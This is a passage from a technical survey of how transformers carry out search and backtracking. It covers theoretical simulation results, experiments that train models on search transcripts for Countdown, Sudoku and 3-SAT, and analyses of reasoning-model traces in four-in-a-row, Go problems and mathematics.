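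The simulation takes extra tokens because, when the machine moves its head one cell to the left, the queue may have to cycle through all its cells before that one comes up again. A run of t steps in s cells can therefore take on the order of t × s tokens.

With a polynomial window, the transformer can solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains all of NP, since a machine can try candidate solutions one at a time and reuse the same memory. It also contains Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. But theorists believe the hardest problems in PSPACE need more than polynomial time, so the model might never finish in practice.

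In December 2025 the same two researchers almost removed the extra cost. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, replaced the single queue with many queues of different lengths. Symbols near the head sit in short queues that come round quickly. Symbols further away sit in longer ones, which the machine needs less often. For a machine with k tapes and a transformer whose number of heads times number of layers is K, each machine step costs on the order of

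s^(6k/K) tokens.

The exponent shrinks as the network grows. With two tapes and K = 6,000, a size that Li and Wang consider realistic for large models, it is 0.002. Even 2⁵⁰⁰ cells would then only about double the work per step, apart from constants. Each head looks back a fixed distance, so the work per token does not increase with the window.

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, October 2026) shortens the written reasoning further by using a looped transformer that makes L rounds before it writes each token. Each token then covers L machine steps, so the number of tokens and the window length both fall by a factor of L. For a machine with 10,000 cells, one setting has 100 rounds per token and a window of about 100 positions, up to constant factors.

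This does not save computation. The model stores separate results for each round, still about 10,000 entries in all, and the total number of rounds is unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the input is already in this store in the right layout, and does not count the work of putting it there. If real looped models worked this way, the length of a visible trace would understate the step-by-step computation behind it. Zhou and Lu offer that only as a conjecture.

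### Written steps against hidden steps

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) compare what a model can compute by writing out steps with what it can compute by latent thought, which means repeating computation on its hidden state without choosing tokens. They represent a calculation as a network of operations, each of which can run only after the results it needs are available. The network's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence.

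A written trace can carry out such a calculation one operation per token, so the number of steps is proportional to the calculation's size. Latent thought needs only as many rounds as the calculation's depth, because each round performs every operation whose inputs are ready. The transformer has to be wide enough to perform all of these operations at once, and in Xu and Sato's construction, the number of parameters increases with the size of the calculation.

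They trained small models on four tasks that suit parallel work. On connectivity in graphs of size 32, a looped transformer reached 99.0% accuracy with six rounds, while a model with chain of thought reached 88.2% with 32 written steps and 100% with 64. On the edit distance between two strings, however, chain of thought reached 94.8% with 64 steps, and the looped transformer reached 90.7% with eight rounds. A round also takes more arithmetic than a token, since the looped model recomputes the whole sequence.

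A model that samples its chain of thought can make a random choice, write it down and build on it, so it can run randomised algorithms. The rounds of latent thought include no random choices. Some counting problems, such as estimating how many true/false settings satisfy certain kinds of formula, have fast randomised methods but no known fast deterministic ones. Xu and Sato prove that if some of these problems have no fast deterministic method, sampled chain of thought can approximate counts that latent thought cannot.

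### Twenty yes/no choices

Twenty yes/no choices have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 complete settings. The counting machine from the start of this section takes about 4.2 million steps to go through them all, on a tape that holds just twenty digits and a marker. A transformer that writes one token per step and keeps them all would produce a transcript of about 4.2 million tokens without checking any conditions. That would fill a 256,000-token context window, which Kolaitis and Sengupta give as a real example, about sixteen times. One more choice doubles the transcript but adds only one cell to the tape.

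The same is true of a search program that works down the tree one choice at a time, because its current path never holds more than twenty decisions. If each new token is compared with every earlier one, the full transcript also requires about 8.8 trillion comparisons per attention head.

If the first three choices already break a condition, both the program and a model that notices the conflict can skip the 131,072 settings that begin with those choices. Skipping nearly all the branches keeps the transcript short, but if the puzzle has no solution, the search still has to rule out every branch.

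Latent thought does not remove the problem either. The search tree for twenty choices is only twenty levels deep, so a looped transformer might need few rounds, but it would have to be wide enough to hold up to a million branches at once.

For larger problems, the limit is time. Transformers that write traces of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in P, so unless P = NP, none of them can solve every 3-SAT problem. If P and NP differ, exact backtracking also needs more than polynomial time in the worst case, even if it can restore earlier states perfectly. Particular problems may still be solvable, since many large 3-SAT problems are easy and a computer can quickly solve even the worst case with twenty choices.

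In theory, plain written search runs out of room long before a program with the same memory would, because every step stays in the context window. A model can avoid this by writing out the current state again so that older text can leave the window, as in Li and Wang's queue, or by erasing finished branches, as in PENCIL.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Every construction above shows that suitable weights exist, but researchers chose those weights by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits on what transformers can compute apply to all transformers, including trained ones, while their proofs of what transformers can compute do not show that training would produce the necessary weights.

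The experiments support this caution. Training fails on long parity problems even though a solution without any trace exists, much as it failed on Saparov and colleagues' larger graphs. Models did learn to write useful traces in the work of Amiri and colleagues and of Xu and Sato, but their training examples spelled out a known algorithm step by step. Zhou and Lu expect looped models to be harder to train, because the text would show only every L-th machine state and next-token training gives no direct guidance on the states in between.

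The proofs also assume that every token is correct, whereas trained models make mistakes. If a model had an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at each token, the chance of at least one error over the 4.2 million tokens of the twenty-choice count would be about 98%. The queue that allows a short window is more exposed to errors than the record of changes, which writes each change once and never copies the rest of the tape. The queue repeatedly copies the whole tape, so a symbol that goes wrong in one turn stays wrong in the next.

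## Can a transformer learn to search from examples of search?

One way to teach a transformer to search in writing is to convert searches into text, including the failed branches, and train it to predict each next token. Training adjusts the weights to reproduce the steps in the text.

### Transcripts that include the failures

In April 2024, Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter transformer in this way, on Countdown puzzles with four numbers and a target between 10 and 100. Twelve simple search programs produced the transcripts. Some were depth-first, and others were breadth-first, examining the states on one level of the tree before moving down to the next. Each program estimated how close a state was to the target and dropped unpromising branches. The estimates were rough, so only about 57% of the 500,000 transcripts reach the target.

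In one transcript, the task is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The transcript lists five possible first moves, with the three numbers each would leave, and labels the results "#0,0" to "#0,4". It then moves to node #0,0, copies out its numbers and lists its moves. After working through the other four first moves in the same way, the search returns to a pair it had found early on, 30 and 12, and subtracts to get 18. A backtrack in this format is a line that names an earlier state, followed by a copy of that state. The transcripts leave out the programs' estimates, so the model has to learn which branches are worth following.

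The researchers also trained an identical model on the same puzzles but showed it only a correct solution to each. On new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the model trained on solutions solved 25.73%, even though the search transcripts contained only 285,000 correct solutions and the other training set contained 500,000. Part of this gain comes from extra computation at test time. The solution-only model commits to three moves, while the searching model explored about 75 states on each puzzle it solved. Qin and colleagues later compared the two approaches at equal compute.

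The searching model did slightly worse than the average of the twelve programs it learned from, which were deliberately weaker than an exhaustive search that would never miss a solution. However, the programs used ordinary code to do the arithmetic and update the state, while the model had to do both in text. It made about 2.2 arithmetic errors per transcript. It was much more reliable at returning to earlier states, jumping to a nonexistent state only about eight times per thousand transcripts.

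Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own attempts, using two methods. With STaR, the model wrote transcripts for training puzzles, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the target. Three rounds raised accuracy to 55.6%, but STaR also tripled the rate of jumps to nonexistent states. APA, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded transcripts for being correct and short. It raised accuracy to 56.5% and cut arithmetic errors to about 0.7 per transcript.

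The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training puzzles that were left unsolved when the researchers generated the data. Another of the twelve programs could presumably have solved some of these. The models solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of the twelve programs could solve, which better measures how far they went beyond their examples.

A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), turns a model's failed Countdown searches into better examples. The researchers replace one state in the failed search with a state on a known solution path, delete everything after it, and let the model continue from there. If the model misses the next state on the path, they repeat the step. The edited transcript still contains the model's wrong turns but leads towards the answer.

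### Putting deductions in a useful order

Some puzzles do not require failed branches. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained transformers with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million Sudokus. The model's output was only a list of cells and their digits. The researchers varied the order of the cells in the training solutions.

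| Order of cells in the training solutions | Whole Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Random | About 1% |
| Left to right, top to bottom | 7.2% |
| The order in which a solver filled them | 87.18% |
| Solver's order, with beam search when answering | 94.21% |

The solver used seven common Sudoku techniques and tried the easier ones first. When cells are filled in the solver's order, the digits already on the grid are enough to work out the next one. In a fixed order, the model may have to give a digit that depends on cells it has not reached yet, and work out all the intermediate steps in a single pass.

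Finding a cell it could fill was harder for the model than filling it correctly. When the researchers told the solver-trained model which cell to fill at each step, the share of cells it got right rose from 94.23% to 99.02%. Beam search also helped. The software kept the five most probable partial solutions and extended all of them, so a poor choice in one did not ruin the others. This departs from purely written search, because ordinary code stores the alternatives and discards the less probable ones.

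The model also learned roughly which digits were still possible in each empty cell, though the training data never stated this. On puzzles it solved correctly, its most favoured digits for a cell overlapped with the solver's list of possible digits by more than 93%, averaged over all empty cells. The results were similar on zebra puzzles, in which clues such as "the person who likes beer lives left of the indigo house" determine who lives where. The model got 91.17% of whole puzzles correct when trained in the solver's order, 79.36% with a fixed order and almost none with a random order.

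Shah and colleagues removed every Sudoku that the seven techniques could not finish, so no puzzle required a guess. They point out that each correctly filled cell is permanent progress, unlike in problems that require backtracking. Their result shows that good examples can teach a model to find the next safe deduction, which reduces the need for search, but not that the model could recover from a wrong guess. One wrong digit made further mistakes more likely.

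### Facts scattered through the transcript

A depth-first search can leave a state for good only after trying every branch below it. In a plain transcript, the evidence that every branch has been tried is spread over many lines, one for each branch, separated by everything explored below those branches. Phua and colleagues call the resulting difficulty scattered retrieval. In May 2026, they measured it on trees with just a root and k branches that end immediately. Each time the model returned to the root, it had to determine whether it had visited all k branches.

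Suppose the model retrieves each fact correctly with probability r, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all k right is then

r × r × … × r = rᵏ.

With r = 0.99, the predicted accuracy is 96% for four branches, 53% for 64 and 28% for 128. Phua and colleagues estimated r from trees with four branches and found that accuracy on wider trees fell as predicted, except at 128 branches, where the errors no longer looked independent.

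More training can raise r. With 64 branches, a model trained on plain transcripts eventually passed 99.9%, which requires an error rate of at most about one fact in 64,000. But it needed around 20 passes through the training data to reach 99%. When the transcript repeated the list of visited branches at each return, models got there in fewer than ten passes. Phua and colleagues call this fix localization, because it puts all the relevant facts next to the decision. Repeating the list made the transcripts about 16 times longer, increasing them from 455 tokens to 7,402.

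In *Transformers in the Dark* (2026), small transformers trained on search get an even stronger form of this help. At each step, they receive a numbered list of all the unvisited states and only have to choose a number, which is easier than remembering the states and writing one out.

### The same state by two routes

A model given a complete description of the current state may not rely on it. Phua and colleagues showed this on solvable 3-SAT problems with 50 variables and 200 conditions. They trained transformers with about six million parameters on 5,000 solver transcripts containing about 150,000 decisions.

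Ordinary code carried out many of the search steps. Suppose the model sets a and b to true, and one condition is "not a, or not b, or c". Code works out that c must now be true, a step called unit propagation. If another condition is "not a, or not b, or not c", code also detects the contradiction. It then writes a block of text describing the current state. The model chooses the next variable and its value, or chooses to backtrack, in which case code returns to the earlier state. When the researchers removed this help, every model solved almost no problems.

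The state block contains everything needed for the right decision, so earlier blocks should not affect it. During training, however, the model can attend to those blocks, and next-token training rewards any pattern that predicts the solver's next action. A solver that follows fixed patterns tends to reach particular states by particular routes, so the route is a useful clue in the training data. Phua and colleagues call a model's reliance on such clues history entanglement.

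Their remedy, selective state attention, is a fixed attention mask. Tokens in a decision block can attend to the problem and to earlier tokens in the same block, but not to earlier blocks. The transcripts and the training objective stay the same. The researchers tested each model with the whole history in its input, and again with only the problem and the current state.

| Model | Solved with full history | Solved with current state only |
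|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, trained on whole transcripts | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Earlier decisions masked, trained on whole transcripts | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary attention, trained on 100,000 separate states | Not tested | 93.0% |

The ordinary model's 4.8% does not prove that it relied on history, because nearly all its training examples had earlier blocks in them and their absence might have confused it. A second test rules out this explanation by leaving the history in place. It used 28,420 pairs of situations in which the model had reached exactly the same state by different routes. The ordinary model preferred the same action in only 71% of pairs, while the masked model always did. On a smaller set of graph-colouring problems, the ordinary model preferred the same action 89% of the time.

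The masked model scored only 28.9% with full history, even though it cannot read that history. Phua and colleagues attribute the low score to new blocks in a long text appearing at later positions than any in training. Running out of space probably also contributed, since about 70% of these runs timed out, compared with about 7% when the text contained only the current state.

Milder measures did not help. Models trained with earlier blocks randomly hidden, or with only the last three visible, solved under 4% of problems when given only the current state. Another model was penalized whenever its answer for a given state depended on the history, and it avoided the penalty by never backtracking. But the table's last row shows that an ordinary transformer can learn the right rule if its training examples are separate states, so the problem is training on whole transcripts, not the architecture.

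Hiding the history works only if the state block is complete. When the block left out the variables' current values, the masked model solved 4.7% of problems with the full transcript in its text, while the ordinary model, which could look back for the missing information, solved 18.2%.

These scores are weak evidence of how well transformers can solve 3-SAT, because the problems were easy with this much outside help. A rule that picked variables at random and backtracked whenever the code reported a conflict solved every 50-variable problem. It read the state directly and had no transcript to manage. The experiment tests what a model learns from transcripts, and only for conflicts already visible. Phua and colleagues also trained two small networks to predict dead ends before any conflict appeared. At some settings the networks never intervened, and at others they cut off good branches and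 lowered the solve rate.

Wrongly abandoning a good branch does far more damage than staying too long on a bad one. One experiment tested this by deliberately adding errors to a perfect dead-end checker. When the checker missed half of all dead ends, the search still solved every problem, because it ran into the conflicts further down. When the checker wrongly rejected 10% of sound states, the solve rate fell to 88.6%, and at 30% it fell to 17.4%. If a path to a solution passes M points where the search might wrongly turn back, and the error rate at each is α, the path survives with probability (1 − α)ᴹ. Problems with several solutions are solved more often than this formula predicts, since another path may survive.

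The masked model mostly made the less harmful error of missing a conflict. On a fixed set of test states, it missed about half of the visible conflicts and wrongly turned back from about 9% of sound states.

### A signal for being on the right track

To abandon the right branches, a search needs some signal of which ones are still promising. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal inside a transformer with only three million parameters. Their task, ChainSearch, is a version of Countdown with six numbers and targets from 100 to 999, in which not every number has to be used. The transcripts mark each return to an earlier state with the word BACK, followed by a copy of that state.

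The transcripts came from a modified version of A*, a standard search method that scores each state by the moves made so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining, and extends the state with the best score. A* keeps many unfinished states in memory and can switch between them, so BACK does not always mean that the search has hit a dead end. In one transcript, the task is to make 202 from 1, 2, 6, 8, 25 and 50. The search starts with 8 × 25 = 200, which is one step from the answer, but goes back and tries 6 × 25 and 6 × 50. It goes back from each of those, computes 8 × 25 = 200 again, and adds 2.

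Training directly on these transcripts worked badly. The model made arithmetic errors, lost track of its numbers and repeated moves. The researchers therefore began with 6.9 million transcripts of random exploration, which did not have to reach the target but taught the model legal moves and the BACK format. The model solved 25% of puzzles after this stage and 71% after further training on the A* transcripts. By then, about 95% of the states it wrote after an arithmetic move were correct. If errors were independent, the chance of getting ten such states in a row right would be about 61%.

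Nwadike and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. One set of probes predicted whether the final answer would be right. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was well above 0.5 early in the transcript and reached about 0.94 by the end. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The late score is less surprising than the early one because the transcript has reached the final expression by then.

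The researchers then tried to improve the search by shifting the model's internal numbers, as it wrote, in the direction that the probes associated with success. They also tried two other ways of finding a direction, including one that optimised it to make correct answers more likely. None of the directions helped consistently. In one test on 256 puzzles, the best settings corrected five wrong answers but spoiled three or four right ones, while another setting corrected three and spoiled seven. Samples this small could miss a gain of about one percentage point, but they rule out a large one.

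A model's internal state can therefore contain information about whether its search is going well, even if researchers have no simple way to use that information to improve the search. The information might be a by-product that the model hardly uses, or it might affect the search in a more complicated way than shifting the internal state in one direction can reproduce.

### From small models to large ones

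Small models allow experiments that are difficult or impossible on commercial ones. Researchers who train a small model know exactly what was in the training data, so they can make sure that no test target appeared there. They can also compute whether each state in a small puzzle is a true dead end. To find out what caused a difference in results, they can train two models that differ in a single respect, as Gandhi and colleagues and Phua and colleagues did. Nwadike and colleagues chose a tiny model partly because testing every layer and position of a model with billions of parameters would take too much computation.

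These error rates probably do not carry over to larger models. The 250-million-parameter Countdown model gave a state the wrong numbers about 18 times per thousand transcripts, while the three-million-parameter ChainSearch model made this mistake on about 5% of its arithmetic moves. The puzzles differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the expectation that larger models copy more reliably. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten links, without written reasoning, also suggests that its r is very close to 1.

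It is harder to predict whether history entanglement shrinks with size. It arises because training rewards using any clue to the next token, and a larger model can pick up more clues. But developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which puts less weight on imitating a particular route. Cutting failed branches out of larger models' traces raised their accuracy, so history affects them, but that experiment did not compare two routes to the same state. Phua and colleagues suggest clearing and rebuilding a pretrained model's context at every decision, but leave the experiment to future work.

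Fine-tuning a model that can already reason can also have a different effect from training one from scratch. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports 100 attempts at each of 80 problems. Training on worked demonstrations lengthened the average trace from 7,148 to 8,361 tokens but made the model backtrack less, on both correct and incorrect attempts. The researchers think the model copied the wordiness of the demonstrations without reasoning more deeply. Reinforcement learning left the total amount of backtracking about the same but moved more of it to problems the model could solve.

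The puzzles in this section also have states that are easy to write down, such as a list of numbers or a table of true and false values. Localization and masking both depend on this. In a long mathematical argument, the state includes which lemmas hold, which approaches have failed and why, and perhaps a hunch about what to try next. Someone would have to decide which of these to keep before hiding the earlier text from a model working on such a problem.

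## Do reasoning models really search when they think, and do their answers depend on it?

The transformers trained on search transcripts wrote in a fixed format, so ordinary code could extract every state they visited. Reasoning models write prose without a set notation for states, so researchers have to reconstruct the search tree from the sentences to find out whether a trace contains a search. They also have to test whether the answer depends on that tree, because a model could write out a convincing search and choose its answer in some other way.

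### From prose to tree

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, used GPT-5 to reconstruct search trees from reasoning traces of a board game. GPT-5 listed every move that a trace explicitly considered and placed each reply under the move it answered. For example, if a trace considers playing at row 2, column 4, expects the opponent to reply at (1,3) or (2,2), and then considers (0,3) instead, the tree has two first moves, with two replies under (2,4) and none under (0,3). Its breadth, the number of first moves, is two, and its depth is also two.

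The extractor has to distinguish moves the model is considering from descriptions of the board. A simple program that collected every coordinate found 18.1 per trace, while a human reader counted 6.3 moves, because models also name squares when they work out where the pieces are.

To check GPT-5's work, a person built trees by hand for 140 traces, ten from each model. Chen and colleagues compared the two versions by edit distance, the number of changes that turn one tree into the other:

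similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (number of nodes in the larger tree).

The average was 0.956. The two trees matched exactly in 75% of traces, and the rest typically differed by a single node. GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at depth one and 84% at depth four, but it also added a few that the human reader had not listed, so the totals at each depth were almost equal. This agreement is good enough for comparing the size and depth of trees across thousands of traces.

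A plain tree does not record the order in which the model considered the moves, so it does not show when the model returned to an abandoned idea. *ReJump* (2025) adds a list of the jumps from node to node. The distance between the end of one branch and the end of the next shows whether the model tried a small variation or switched to something quite different.

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts a time stamp on every node for the same reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the trees, and two experts who checked 300 of them agreed with it 93% to 98% of the time, depending on the feature. The least reliable feature was whether a branch had ended in a win or a loss.

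Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) represented reasoning about grid logic puzzles as a graph, in which each node is a claim such as "row 3, column 4 is 9" and each link is an inference. Ordinary code can check the claims against the puzzle, but not the links. The researchers inspected 200 extracted inferences by hand and found 75.5% fully correct, counting a single missing premise as an error.

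### The four-in-a-row tournament

Chen and colleagues used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first player to get four in a row wins. The game is rarer online than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory. Psychologists had also studied how people plan when playing it.

Each pair of the 27 models played four games. Thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 full traces in 1,092 games.

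Models that wrote larger trees won more often, but comparing different models cannot show why, since a better model might do more of everything. The researchers also ran one model, GPT-OSS-120B, at medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, it wrote larger trees and won more games with the same weights. This is the study's best evidence that more written reasoning produces better play. It does not show that the extra search was the cause, because a longer trace also leaves more room to read the board carefully and check threats.

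The trees were shallow. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. A 2023 study by Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found that people playing the same game look 4 to 6 moves ahead, and that stronger players look further. But the study inferred people's search depth from the moves they chose, while the figure for models counts only what they wrote. A model may also look a move or two ahead inside the network.

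Breadth and depth tended to rise together across models, so Chen and colleagues fitted the win rate to both at once. Breadth predicted winning (p = 0.0025), but depth did not (p = 0.82). With so few models and two correlated predictors, the fit could easily miss a modest benefit from depth.

### Which rule predicts the move?

The researchers then tried to predict each move from the tree in its trace. They gave every board position a score, h, which counts each side's unblocked pairs, threes and fours and adds value for pieces near the centre. They fitted the weights in h to each model's own moves. Keeping the scoring the same, they compared rules for combining the scores.

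The minimax rule is the standard one for two-player games. It assumes that each player will choose the best option available:

- V(s) = h(s) if the tree stops at position s;
- V(s) = the largest V among the next positions if the model is to move;
- V(s) = the smallest V among the next positions if the opponent is to move.

The myopic rule scores the position right after each first move and ignores everything below it. A small invented tree shows the difference. The model can play A or B, and in its trace it considers two replies to each.

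| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Score straight after the move | 5 | 3 |
| Scores after the opponent's two replies | −4 and 6 | 2 and 4 |
| Myopic value | 5 | 3 |
| Minimax value | −4 | 2 |

The myopic rule chooses A, which looks strong until the opponent finds the right reply. The minimax rule chooses B. To compare the rules with real play, the researchers made each move's probability proportional to e^V, where V is the move's value under a given rule. The myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, and the minimax rule gives it about 0.2%, so if the model plays A, that counts heavily in favor of the myopic rule.

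The myopic rule predicted moves better than minimax for all 13 models with enough usable trees. Only the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only minimax was right on 512. A mixed rule gave the deeper values a weight γ between 0 and 1, and the best γ was close to zero for every model. A rule that ignored the tree and scored every legal move did worse than the myopic rule, so the candidates listed in the trace do help predict the choice.

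Chen and colleagues tested whether their method could tell the rules apart by simulating players that followed each one. It identified the right rule for 12 of the 13 models. They also tried a more general scoring that counts every combination of pieces in a line of four. The myopic rule still fitted better for every model, but γ rose to 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for three of them. In the small tree above, the mixed rule switches from A to B once γ passes 0.25, so a weight of 0.44 can change which move it picks.

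Despite this result, the models may still account for what the opponent might do, because the score already counts the opponent's unblocked threes. A position with one of those is lost on the next move, so a player who weighs them heavily avoids an immediate loss without looking ahead. The relative weight on the opponent's threats was the only fitted parameter that predicted which models won more.

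The comparison may also be biased against minimax, because traces explore some moves more than others. Minimax scores a move after the opponent's best reply if the trace lists replies to it, but otherwise the move keeps its usually higher score from before any reply. If the trace had listed no replies to A, for example, A's minimax value would be 5, and the rule would choose A. If models give the most attention to the moves they are about to play, minimax will tend to undervalue those moves. The test with simulated players cannot rule this out, since it uses the trees as they are.

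### Deleting parts of the trace

A prediction rule shows that the tree and the move are correlated. To test for causation, Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of the traces by its role, such as reading the board, analysing a candidate or announcing the decision. The researchers removed some paragraphs, gave the model the shortened trace as its own reasoning, and made it move immediately, using at most 64 new tokens. They always removed the final decision so the model could not repeat it.

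| What else they did to the trace | Turns on which the move changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Removed the largest branch about another move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Removed the whole branch about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Removed that branch, but kept paragraphs naming only the model's own first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| Also kept paragraphs naming only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

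The models' moves clearly depended on the text, since removing the analysis of the chosen move changed the decision on a third or more of turns. On the other turns, the model chose the same move without that analysis, but it still had the paragraphs about the board and possible threats, and the network can do some of the evaluation itself. The low rates of change after removing the analysis of an unchosen move are little evidence either way, because removing a worse option does not change which option is best.

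Chen and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the deeper lines have almost no effect on the decision. The deletions are good evidence that the text matters, but weak evidence for this conclusion. The paragraphs that name only the first move include verdicts such as "this move looks strong", which the model may have reached because of the deeper lines. Similarly, once a search program has passed a branch's value up to the first move, it can discard the branch without changing its choice. A stronger test would change one of the deeper lines and let the model write the verdict again.

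If the models do ignore their own lookahead, doing so may be reasonable. One explanation Chen and colleagues offer is that imagined positions become less reliable the further ahead they are.

### Go problems with known answers

In a life-and-death problem in Go, the solver must find the move that saves a group of stones or kills one of the opponent's. A wrong move often looks good until the opponent finds the best reply, so the solver has to read ahead. Because each problem has a known answer, one can measure how much of a search went to the right move.

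Bai and colleagues tested models on 600 of these problems in August 2026. In one version the model chose among four moves, and in the other it had to find the move itself. The score is the percentage of correct first moves.

| | Easy, four options | Easy, no options | Hard, four options | Hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 32.3 | 17.0 | 33.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 40.0 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 7.2 |
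| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0 | 27.8 | 34.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Unguided tree search | 33.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 1.0 |
| KataGo | 97.0 | 49.0 | 58.0 | 43.0 |

On the hard problems, all nine language models in the study scored between 26% and 34% when given four options, not much better than the 25% or so that guessing would score.

The two comparison programs each had a budget of 200 tries per problem. The unguided program used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many lines to the end and uses the results to choose where to search next. It started with no preference among the moves and built trees averaging 7,200 nodes on easy problems with options, compared with about 20 for the open reasoning models. The other program, KataGo, is a strong Go program that also searches a tree, but it uses a neural network trained on Go to identify promising moves.

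With four options to choose from, unguided search did about as well as the weaker language models. Without options it scored 5% or less, and most of the language models did better, so they evidently know something about what a good move looks like. KataGo was far ahead on the hard problems, but it combines search with expert knowledge of Go, so the gap does not measure how much the language models would gain from searching better. On easy problems without options, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat KataGo by 65% to 49%. KataGo plays to win the whole game, so it may sometimes have preferred a move elsewhere on the board.

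The open models spent much of their search on wrong moves and did not look far ahead. When given four options, Kimi K2.5, the strongest open model on the easy problems, spent between 67% and 75% of the nodes in its traces on the three wrong moves, depending on difficulty. Equal attention to all four options would give 75%. Without options, the share spent on wrong moves was 82% on easy problems and over 92% on the rest. The deepest line in its traces averaged about five steps on hard problems, including the final verdict, while the correct solutions averaged 11.9 moves.

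Bai and colleagues combine several such measures into a search-efficiency score. Half of it depends on the share of the search spent on the right move, and the rest on how early that move appears. The score has a 0.91 correlation with accuracy, partly because of how it is defined. A model that plays the right move has nearly always considered it, and a model that never considers it does badly on both the score and accuracy. In the unsuccessful traces, the researchers also found errors other than poor search, including misread boards, wrong coordinates and stones that the model had lost track of.

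### What "wait" marks

The Go traces show what kind of backtracking these models do. For a search program, any switch to another first move is a backtrack, but Bai and colleagues keep the word for something narrower, a return to a candidate that the trace has already examined. Their figures for switches between first moves and for the number of different first moves make it possible to work out how often this happens. A trace that examines each candidate once makes one fewer switch than it has candidates, and every further switch is a return:

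returns = switches − (candidates − 1).

On easy problems without options, Kimi K2.5 averaged 6.5 switches among 6.4 candidates, or about 1.1 returns to an earlier candidate per trace. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.8 switches among 5.6 candidates, or about 0.2 returns. The extraction merges repeated moves, so these figures leave out returns that add nothing new. The models mostly went through the candidates once and seldom reopened one to look deeper.

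In mathematics, much of a long reasoning trace repeats earlier work. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that DeepSeek-R1's traces follow a regular pattern. The model states the problem, breaks it down and reaches an interim answer, then goes through cycles of reconsidering, often starting with "wait" or "alternatively", before giving a final answer. Early cycles often set up the problem in a new way, while later ones tend to re-examine setups the model has already tried, a habit the researchers call rumination.

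Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, measured how often reconsidering changes the answer. They collected about 9,400 traces from three open 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. In each trace they marked the answer proposals, which are sentences that give an answer at a point where the model could plausibly stop.

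The traces contained about eight proposed answers on average, but in about 87% of traces they were all the same. A word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" came just after at least half of the proposals in the middle of a trace, compared with about 2% or fewer of the final ones. So a "wait" after an answer usually introduces a check that leads back to the same answer. Counts of such words, like the one in *The Value Axis*, therefore overstate how often a model changes its answer.

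For example, on a competition problem whose answer is 107, the model wrote that it thought the answer was 107, and then that an olympiad problem might have a smaller answer.

Some revision does take place, since 11% to 16% of traces, depending on the model, proposed at least two different answers. This count misses approaches that the model dropped before reaching an answer, which make up most of the dead ends in a search. Still, the last stretch of a trace is better described as checking than as backtracking.

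Berdoz and colleagues found similar results on grid puzzles. They separated the claims that led to a correct solution from those that came after it or only served to check it, and found that longer traces had relatively more checking (a correlation of 0.53). They also scored how focused the reasoning was by following the links from each trace's starting claims. The score is 0 if the reasoning spreads evenly over all the claims in the trace and 1 if it passes only through the claims that state the solution. It was almost uncorrelated with length (−0.05). Using more tokens did not overcome the models' difficulty with the hardest puzzles, of which GPT-5 solved 5.7%. Traces that restated earlier claims more often were slightly more focused, which fits Phua and colleagues' finding that a model decides better when the relevant facts are close by.

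Some of this checking may be unnecessary. To find a signal of confidence inside the models, Cheng and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after its proposals, then computed the average difference between its internal activations at high and at low ratings. When they added this difference as the model continued from an answer partway through its trace, the model made about four fewer later proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little effect on accuracy. Subtracting the difference made the traces longer.

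Adding it from the start shortened the traces by 8% to 20%, but average accuracy fell a little in all three models. On the 2026 AIME competition, Olmo 3 dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%, a difference of six traces out of 120. When the researchers waited to add it until the model had written 5,000 tokens, the score was 79.2%. The differences are small, but they suggest that doubt is more useful early in a trace, while the model is still choosing an approach, than after it has settled on an answer.

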